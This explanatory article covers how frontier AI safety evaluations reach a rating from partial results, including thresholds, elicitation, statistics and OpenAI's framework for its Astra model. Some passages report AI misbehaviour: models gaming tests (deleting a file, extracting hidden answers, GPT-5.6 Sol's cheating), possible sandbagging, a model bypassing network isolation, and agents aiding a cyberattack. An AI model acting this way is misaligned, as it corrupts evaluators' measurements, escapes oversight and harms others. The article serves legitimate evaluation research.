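# Preliminary and completed safety evaluations: when partial results justify withholding a frontier AI model

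## What a safety evaluation measures and when it counts as complete

Companies that build advanced AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and sometimes they hold a model back before they have finished testing. OpenAI did this on 7 August 2026, when it paused part of its work on an unreleased model called Astra because of what it called "preliminary evaluations" in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting before the tests are finished looks odd, since developers run them to decide what to do with a model.

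A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Its abilities are not designed one by one but emerge from training on very large amounts of data, and the developer learns what the model can do by testing it. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that no tool yet gives a full understanding of these models, so testers have to estimate their abilities indirectly. The paper defines an evaluation as the process of assessing an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. In safety work the purpose is a decision, such as whether to release the model or how tightly to control access to it.

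### Capability, safeguards and alignment

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to bring out its full ability. They might give it a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can write code that exploits the flaw. Safeguard tests assume that the dangerous ability exists and measure whether the developer's protections keep people from using it. Testers act as attackers, looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and recording how often these work. Alignment tests examine how the model itself behaves when no user has any bad intent. Testers set an ordinary task, leave open a forbidden shortcut, such as a server the model has no permission to enter, and watch whether the model stays within its instructions.

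*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, in which capability tests establish whether safeguards are necessary and attacks on the safeguards establish whether they are sufficient. The paper treats misalignment separately because the adversary is the AI system itself rather than a person.

Treating these tests as one causes confusion because a high score means different things in each. A high score on a hacking benchmark suggests more risk, while a high refusal rate suggests less. The tests also need different versions of the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, staff run capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, since a capable model that often refused would otherwise look harmless. Safeguard tests need the protections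 switched on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported results of all three kinds for Astra, but a finding about capability alone set off the August pause, and good behaviour does not lower a capability rating.

### From a threat to a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical, the higher one, needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

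Gekker and colleagues derive a threshold in a worked example. An authority must decide whether to allow an AI system that could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. It is concerned only about insiders, who already work at the sites. An insider can program and knows the network, so the authority would learn little from testing for those skills. An insider probably can't move from one machine in the network to other, more important ones. The threshold could therefore be the ability to write malicious code that makes this move and is highly likely to evade standard security software. They add that a threshold should be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat and easy to resolve, so that experts looking at the same results agree on whether the model exceeds it. They want any debate about the definition to happen while the test is being designed.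 Company thresholds are not always this easy to resolve. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and competent reviewers could disagree about how many systems that requires.

Even with a clear threshold, testers still have to build a test that measures the right ability. Gekker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a test of whether a model can discover unknown flaws in software. Every version of this test has some defect. If the testers use a flaw that appeared in the training data, the model may reproduce a remembered solution. If they use a newer one, the model may look it up online. If they cut the internet connection, the test no longer matches the conditions of a real attacker, who has one.

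The result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's testers use the strongest settings and the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. A different team with a better scaffold might get more out of the same model, so OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would under real conditions, could also distort the result.

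### Why testing takes weeks

Developers usually begin with automated benchmarks, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. These tests are quick to repeat and make it easy to compare a new model with an older one. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing has to keep pace. But a benchmark only approximates the ability that matters. A set of known flaws with known solutions measures skill at problems people have already solved, and once a model solves them all, testers can't tell from the score how much more it could do.

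OpenAI uses the term "deep dive" for expert work that checks the results of automated tests. Security specialists may have the model search a current operating system for unreported flaws, and the company may commission laboratory studies to assess biological risks. This work shows whether skill on a benchmark carries over to a realistic target. It takes longer than automated testing because people have to design the exercises and interpret the model's output, including whether an apparent break-in really works.

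Outside testers are independent and may use different methods. Shah and colleagues advise developers to keep the people who attack the safeguards separate from the people who build them, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. Deeper access takes more time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to resources such as source code, training data and unfinished models, as well as conversations with OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's part alone will occupy a team of six for four months. These engagements cover alignment and safeguards, so they are only a rough guide to how long outside work on a capability rating would take. For comparison, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning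 about Astra and its confirmed rating.

Reviewers use only existing measurements. At OpenAI, staff compile the benchmark results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel considers both the scores and how sound the methods were. For example, it should give less weight to a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data.

In practice, the stages of evaluation overlap with the model's development, so results arrive while the model is still changing. The version tested one month may be weaker than the version that exists the next. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

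### Preliminary and completed evaluations

A preliminary evaluation consists of the results available before testers and reviewers finish their planned work. An evaluation is complete once they have finished and the responsible body has decided whether the model crosses a threshold. The word "preliminary" describes the stage of an evaluation and is a poor guide to its quality. For example, OpenAI's August statement on Astra drew on expert assessments as well as the company's own tests.

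Some developers use "preliminary" more narrowly, for a planned screening step. Under the Anthropic policy that METR quotes, a preliminary assessment tested whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its gain on automated tests matched at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, compares its model's benchmark scores with those of an outside model that is definitely below the threshold. If G42's model scores lower, the company presumes that its model is also below the threshold.

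People have to decide when testing is complete, because testers could always try another prompt or a larger computing budget. Someone at the company draws up the list of tests, the panel decides whether it has seen enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, describes the finding on a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

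*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, explains why this judgement is hard. Tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but their purpose is to find an upper bound. The critique proposes that developers add a safety buffer to the measured result, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would add. This seems right, but choosing the size of the buffer also requires judgement.

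Abilities can also come to light after release, because users try things that the testers did not think of and the tools around a model improve even when the model stays the same. A completed evaluation therefore reflects the methods available at the time, and developers expect to reopen it. Microsoft repeats its initial screening at least every six months. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send regulators an updated report at the same interval for their most capable models on the market. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold.

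### Above, below, or "cannot rule out"

Reviewers can find that a model is above a threshold, that it is below it, or that they cannot rule out that it is above. The third finding means the evidence shows neither that the model is below the threshold nor that it is above it.

The phrase is literally true of any model that nobody has tested. It becomes informative when testers have run tests that could have cleared the model but did not. If a model cannot exploit known flaws in poorly protected software, even after a serious effort at elicitation, testers can reasonably conclude that it will not break into hardened systems. If it does exploit those flaws, they can no longer draw that conclusion from the test, but they have not yet seen it break into a hardened system either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a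 threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has.

When early tests are inconclusive, developers usually investigate further. G42 moves to in-depth evaluations when its first tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability, and OpenAI's panel can ask for a deep dive. If a developer acts on a risk level before deciding whether the model has reached it, the model has a provisional rating. That rating may turn out to be a false alarm, meaning the model has not reached the threshold. The opposite error is a missed crossing, in which the developer fails to rate a model above a threshold it has reached. Gekker and colleagues warn that needless strictness can limit a model's benefits and weaken trust in evaluations when a real risk appears. A developer that rates provisionally accepts more false alarms to reduce missed crossings.

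### What withholding can mean

Withholding a model covers delaying, limiting or cancelling its release, as well as restricting its use inside the company. The mildest form is a delay while testing continues. A limited release gives some people access before others, or makes some functions available first. For example, OpenAI planned to release Astra but initially restrict its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. The most severe form is taking a model out of use altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

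Delaying release does not address dangers that arise before release. Thieves could steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a misaligned model could do damage from inside the developer's own network. Developers can address these dangers by restricting internal use, for instance by cutting a model's access to networks and tools, or go further and halt development. METR found conditions for stopping release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for stopping development in eight. G42 distinguishes the two most clearly. It restricts deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection for deployment, and it pauses further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security.

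A developer may have to restrict testing itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training bypassed its network isolation, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Such a halt also delays the tests needed to complete a rating.

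A pause is weak evidence that a company has found a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's September halt was a response to something a model did and would have made sense whatever the model's rating. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident.

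## Why a strong early result can count for more than a weak one

A developer can withhold a model because of an early success without waiting for testing to end. If the model breaks into a test system in the first week, later results won't change the fact that it did. An early failure is less conclusive, because the model may succeed later with a better prompt or a longer run.

### What a success establishes and a failure leaves open

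A model that completes a task shows that it can do it, so the result is a lower bound on the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. No principled method exists for telling which. One working combination of prompt, tools and computing budget is enough to prove that a model can do a task, but proving that it cannot would require ruling out every combination, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

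GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt and all of them with several, according to Barnett and Thiergart. Clearing the model on the first result would have been a mistake, while later failures could not have cancelled the second result because the model had already shown it could exploit the flaws.

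A small computing budget can hide an ability in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. A harder exercise, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An early round of tests on a small budget would have recorded all of these as failures. Models run out of budget first on the longest tasks, which are probably also the closest to a serious attack.

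A failure is more informative when a larger token budget would be unlikely to change it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) plots scores against tokens used for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. If a score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the test has measured only part of what the model can do, but if the curve has gone flat, more tokens would probably add little. On FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added almost 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, which contains medical questions, a far larger budget increase added about 0.3 points.

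Failures are especially hard to interpret in cybersecurity, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's narrow tasks were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens. Even if a model stops improving with more tokens, it might improve again with a different scaffold. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve new tasks. A failure above such a budget would be better evidence that a model can't do a task than a failure below it.

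A high score can also understate a model's capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The tasks were too short to show where the models' reliability would begin to fall.

Tests for misuse can stop short of a model's absolute limit. Shah and colleagues aim for the level that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, although they leave open how much testing this requires. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such tests could work in principle if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they think that current evaluations fall short of this and that testers might not match a state's resources. A misaligned model that acts on its own is a harder problem because it might use abilities that no tester found.

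Placing a model below a threshold therefore takes a lot of work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a structured argument that a model lacks a dangerous cyber ability. Testers document how they tried to elicit the ability and give the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers. They also fine-tune the model on successful solutions to check that it was not hiding its ability. Part of the argument still rests on an unsupported assumption. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same caution even when testers find no dangerous capability and the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

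It takes much less evidence to find that the model may be above the threshold than to conclude that it is below. One strong result can be enough to make the conclusion that it is below unjustified.

### How many failures rule out a success

Repeating a test makes failure more informative, but only slowly. Suppose that a model has the same probability *p* of success on every run and that testers see *n* failures in a row. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004), Carter and Woolson use this fact to interpret small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. They find the highest rate still compatible with the data by setting the chance equal to the error that the researcher will accept, written α:

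(1 − *p*)^*n* = α, which gives *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

At the usual 95% confidence level, α is 0.05. With 10 runs and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ruling out lower rates takes many more failed runs.

| Success rate to exclude | Failures in a row needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

In their example of malicious code that spreads through a network, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at a 10% success rate. Testers would need 29 straight failures on a single task to rule out that rate. Published tests often use far fewer runs. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition, which is reasonable for comparing models, but five straight failures on a task would not rule out a success rate as high as 45%.

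Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. However, some failed attempts alert the defenders, which makes a 5% rate much less useful to the attacker. The success rate that testers need to rule out therefore depends on the threat.

One success in 10 runs refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task. The success rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% lower limit of about 0.5% and a 95% upper limit of about 39%. To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent runs. A developer can often meet this standard by repeating a successful set-up a few times, whereas ruling out a 1% success rate takes hundreds of runs.

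These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the set-up stays the same. If the scaffold is poor, 299 failures rule out a 1% success rate only for that scaffold. The calculations also cover a single task, while a capability threshold usually covers many. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask two questions about a study that found no side effects: how thorough were the detection methods, and how many patients did the researchers follow and for how long? In AI testing, the first question is about elicitation, and evaluators can't answer it by repeating the same runs.

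### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change a developer's earlier belief. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above a threshold. An early benchmark gives a strong result 90% of the time if the model is above the threshold and 15% of the time if it is below. For 1,000 imaginary models of this kind, the results would be:

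| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong early result | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Weak early result | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 300 models with a strong result, 180 are above the threshold, so a strong result raises the probability from 20% to 60%. Of the 700 models with a weak result, 20 are above it, so a weak result lowers the probability to about 3%.

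The strong result counts for more because of how it affects the developer's decision, even though the weak result shifts the odds more. The weak result divides the odds that the model is above the threshold by 8.5, while the strong result multiplies them by 6. Suppose the developer will treat a model as below the threshold only if the chance of being wrong is under 1%. A weak result leaves a 3% chance that the model is above the threshold, so the developer has to keep testing. A strong result makes it more likely than not that the model is above the threshold, which is a good reason to take precautions while testing continues.

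If the developer tolerates a 1% chance that the model has reached the level, it cannot rule the level out after either result, just as it could not before the test, when the chance was 20%. If it tolerates a 5% chance, a weak result would be enough to rule the level out. When a company says it cannot rule out a level but doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether it puts the chance at, say, 2% or 60%.

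The 90% figure deserves the most suspicion because it depends on elicitation. If poor elicitation meant that only half of the models above the threshold scored strongly, a weak result would leave a 13% chance that the model was above it. To reach the 1% tolerance with a single weak result, the benchmark would have to give strong scores to about 97% of such models. With the original numbers, a second weak result would lower the chance to 0.3%, but only if the two tests miss models above the threshold for unrelated reasons. Two benchmarks that use the same scaffold probably share its weaknesses.

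If the benchmark's false-alarm rate were 50% rather than 15%, a strong result would raise the probability only from 20% to 31%. The case for acting on an early result therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking false alarms are uncommon.

### How a strong result can mislead

A model may have seen the test during training. Gekker and colleagues describe an exercise in which a model had to extract a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a file. The model wrote out a command and the output it would have produced, but never ran the command. It then submitted the correct flag from memory. The score showed that the model could reproduce this answer, but not whether it could find new ones.

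Testers can reduce this risk by writing new exercises or disguising old ones. Gekker and colleagues suggest changing an exercise until recognising the original is harder than solving the new version, although they admit this is difficult to check. Testers can also read the transcripts, where it is easy to spot a model using details from a file it has not opened. If the model finds a flaw that nobody has reported, it cannot have memorised the solution.

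A model can also pass by cheating. In another case that Gekker and colleagues report, a model had to produce text identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced an empty text and got a nearly perfect score. A careful tester could fix that broken task, but when a model cheats often and on many tasks, the whole measurement becomes doubtful.

This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected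 cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
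| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The usual method may give too low an estimate, since the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do and gives a result far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. The lowest estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, while the highest would have made it look like an enormous advance.

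METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Testers can still rule out a capability level after a high reading if they have other good evidence. However, OpenAI supplied some of the evidence about its own model and had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

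Testers should be more reluctant to discard a result because the model cheated when the threshold concerns hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into some of its submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. This fails the programming task, but it also shows some skill at getting around a computer's restrictions. A tester who only marked the attempt as invalid could lose evidence of the ability that the threshold describes.

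A benchmark can also cause false alarms if it poorly represents a real attack. Evaluators have often measured cyber ability with exercises from CSAW, a hacking competition. Gekker and colleagues note that some of these exercises have little to do with security, such as one that involves getting through a maze with a standard search method. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, a test of knowledge alone overstates risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to provide them.

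Refusals matter less for a capability rating, since testers deliberately use a version of the model that rarely refuses. Doubt about how realistic the benchmarks are is more serious, because it weakens any claim that the model is above the threshold. It weakens a finding of "cannot rule out" less, since that finding leaves open whether the model is above the threshold. Benchmarks can also understate the danger, because a real attacker may try approaches that the testers did not allow. In-depth tests on realistic targets are the best way to resolve this uncertainty.

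The conditions of the test matter for strong results as well as weak ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, warns that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". If a model succeeds only with a very large amount of compute, the developer should ask whether the attackers it is worried about could get that much.

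Finally, selecting the strongest of several early results can itself produce a high score. In the invented example, suppose the developer runs 10 independent benchmarks, each with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and reacts to the strongest result. A model below the threshold would then give at least one strong result about 80% of the time. A model above the threshold would nearly always do so too, so an alarming result would raise the probability that the model is above the threshold only from 20% to 24%.

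To prevent this, testers can choose the benchmarks and alarm levels in advance and report every result. Gekker and colleagues also recommend some overlap between tests, so that testers can use similar tasks to check whether a success was luck. Selection is mainly a problem for benchmark scores. If experts have confirmed that a model broke into a realistic, well-defended system, it matters little how many other tests the model failed.

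### Early stopping in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long acted on unfinished evidence. In many clinical trials, a monitoring committee conducts an interim analysis, looking at the data before the trial ends. If a treatment already appears to work, continuing the trial denies it to the patients in the comparison group, but the committee may be acting on a lucky run of results if it stops the trial.

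The more often researchers look at their data, the more likely they are to see such a run. A trial with a single analysis at the end is normally designed to have a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that, without adjustment for repeated analyses, this rate rose above 8% with two analyses and to about 11% with four. A developer that tests every new version of a model and reacts to the first high score faces the same problem.

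*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers control the error by fixing stopping boundaries before the trial starts. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires a much more extreme result early on. In a trial with one interim look at the halfway point, the test statistic must reach about 2.78 at that point, compared with 1.96 in a trial that has only a final analysis. In the A/B testing comparison, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one interim look with these boundaries increased the maximum sample size only slightly, from 500 to no more than 519.

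Fixing the rule in advance also stops researchers from choosing a standard that suits the result. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, tells researchers to explain any interim analyses and to name who will see the results and who will decide whether to stop. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for the same openness about stopping guidelines when researchers publish. However, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that protocols often leave the guidelines vague or omit them. *When enough is enough* describes FEAST, a trial of fluid treatment for critically ill children in Africa that had no explicit stopping rule. Its protocol required "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better and left the monitoring committee to decide what counted as proof.

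Even with a good stopping rule, trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it. A trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has inflated its results, and *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* warns readers to expect smaller effects from similar later trials. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review of 143 such trials, which had recruited an average of 63% of their planned patients. The trials with fewer outcome events, such as heart attacks or deaths, reported larger effects.

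In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) estimated how much these trials exaggerate a drug's benefit by simulating a million trials in which they knew each drug's true effect. About 47,000 trials crossed the stopping boundary at the interim analysis. In these trials, the drug appeared to reduce the risk of a bad outcome by a median of 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Almost nine in ten overstated the benefit, but fewer than 1% involved a harmful drug.

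This suggests that a developer should take an early high score seriously but expect later measurements to be lower. The reassuring figure on direction covers only harmful drugs, though, and just 5% of the simulated drugs were harmful. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs worked, the exaggeration grew. Likewise, a developer should be more sceptical of a single high score if earlier evidence placed the model far below a threshold.

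The comparison with clinical trials fits benchmark scores and time horizons better than it fits a working exploit. A trial measures an average across many patients, and chance can make an ineffective treatment look effective. Benchmark scores and time horizons are also averages, so they can be too high for the same reason. But once experts have confirmed that a model produced a working exploit without help or prior knowledge, further testing may show that the model rarely succeeds, but not that the exploit was a statistical accident.

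Withholding a model is also more like stopping a trial for harm than stopping it for benefit. The protocol of a British aspirin trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, states that stopping for harm should require less evidence, because patient safety comes first. It also warns that repeatedly checking the interim data can produce a temporary signal of harm as well as of benefit. Stopping a trial early means losing much of the data it would have produced, whereas a developer can keep testing a model while withholding it.

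Carter and Woolson accept a higher rate of false positives in small pilot studies than researchers would allow in a large final trial. A false positive in a pilot study leads to another trial, while one in a late-stage trial could expose many patients to a treatment that does not work. A developer can justify the same leniency for a provisional high rating only if it then completes the evaluation and is prepared to withdraw the rating.

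## How developers' rules turn incomplete evidence into a rating

Like clinical researchers, AI developers can set their rules before they see the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that set the thresholds and review steps before testing begins, but they differ on what to do while the evidence is incomplete.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI designed it to prevent severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it would create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

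Each level has two alternative definitions for cybersecurity:

| Level | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
| Critical | With tools but no human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

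A hardened target is a system whose owners have taken serious steps to protect it. Either alternative is enough for a model to reach Critical, so reviewers need good reasons to reject both before placing a model below that level. Suppose a model finds serious unknown flaws in two hardened targets. Two is probably not "many", so the model doesn't clearly meet the first alternative. But reviewers could hardly be confident that it would fail on a third target or that it could not plan an attack of its own.

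### From a test score to a decision

The procedure applies to any new model or update that could plausibly reach a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, staff choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) to assess during development.

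Before deployment, each of these models goes through the scalable evaluations. OpenAI calls the preset score on each test an indicative threshold. The company wants its tests to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed crossings. With a lower threshold, the tests catch more of the dangerous models but also flag more of the harmless ones. In the framework, OpenAI gives no figures for these thresholds and doesn't say which error it would rather make.

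Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review panel, decides what to do next. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. OpenAI doesn't say what happens to a model that scores above an indicative threshold and then does poorly in the deep dive. The panel could presumably clear it, since the framework calls for judging the evidence as a whole.

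The panel does not have to order a deep dive even when automated tests suggest that a model is at or near Critical, because it "retains discretion" over when to request one.

The panel's findings are only recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can act without the panel. Leadership also appoints the panel's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI also has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. This arrangement lets OpenAI respond to an early result within days, but it also lets the executive who bears the commercial cost of a delay overrule the people who recommended it, unless the board steps in.

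### What OpenAI's rules require before a rating is final

In its framework, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It promises to account for this uncertainty but doesn't say how large the allowance should be. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI wants testers either to find a method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

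Work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". This standard is harder to meet than "cannot rule out". If a model has a 5% chance of being above a threshold, a cautious reviewer would not rule that out, but the model doesn't appear likely to cross it.

OpenAI is stricter about the Critical level. It calls for "extreme caution" with models that have reached this level or are "forecasted to reach" it, and requires additional safeguards during their development, regardless of release plans. A forecast can rest on the trend across earlier models, so this clause could apply before anyone has tested the new one.

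The strongest clause requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard before building it, but the general rule for Critical models is stricter and requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, so OpenAI would have to write the Critical standard before it could lift a halt.

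It's also unclear when the halt begins. The framework lists it beside the definition of Critical, which suggests that it applies once a model meets that definition. The clause on forecasts requires extra safeguards but doesn't mention a halt. The framework could be read strictly, so that a model that might be Critical triggers the halt, or leniently, so that the halt waits for a formal finding. The difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra.

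None of these clauses requires OpenAI to rate a model Critical because it cannot rule the level out. The closest statement is in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, where OpenAI gives an example of a safety margin. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This describes past practice, and OpenAI does not promise to do the same again. Neither document sets out a procedure for lifting such a rating.

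### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached it. It had not done so by 18 August 2026, when it announced a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face incident and "preliminary evidence" about Astra.

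Some of OpenAI's new rules took effect before the rewritten text was ready. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that checks every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. Using Sol as the threshold avoids much of the difficulty of rating a model, because comparing a new model with an existing one is easier than deciding whether it could break into many hardened systems. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do.

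On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model under the existing framework, which the company had expected to update beforehand. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the April 2025 definition was still in use at the end of October, when OpenAI released a cheaper model that also met the Critical threshold.

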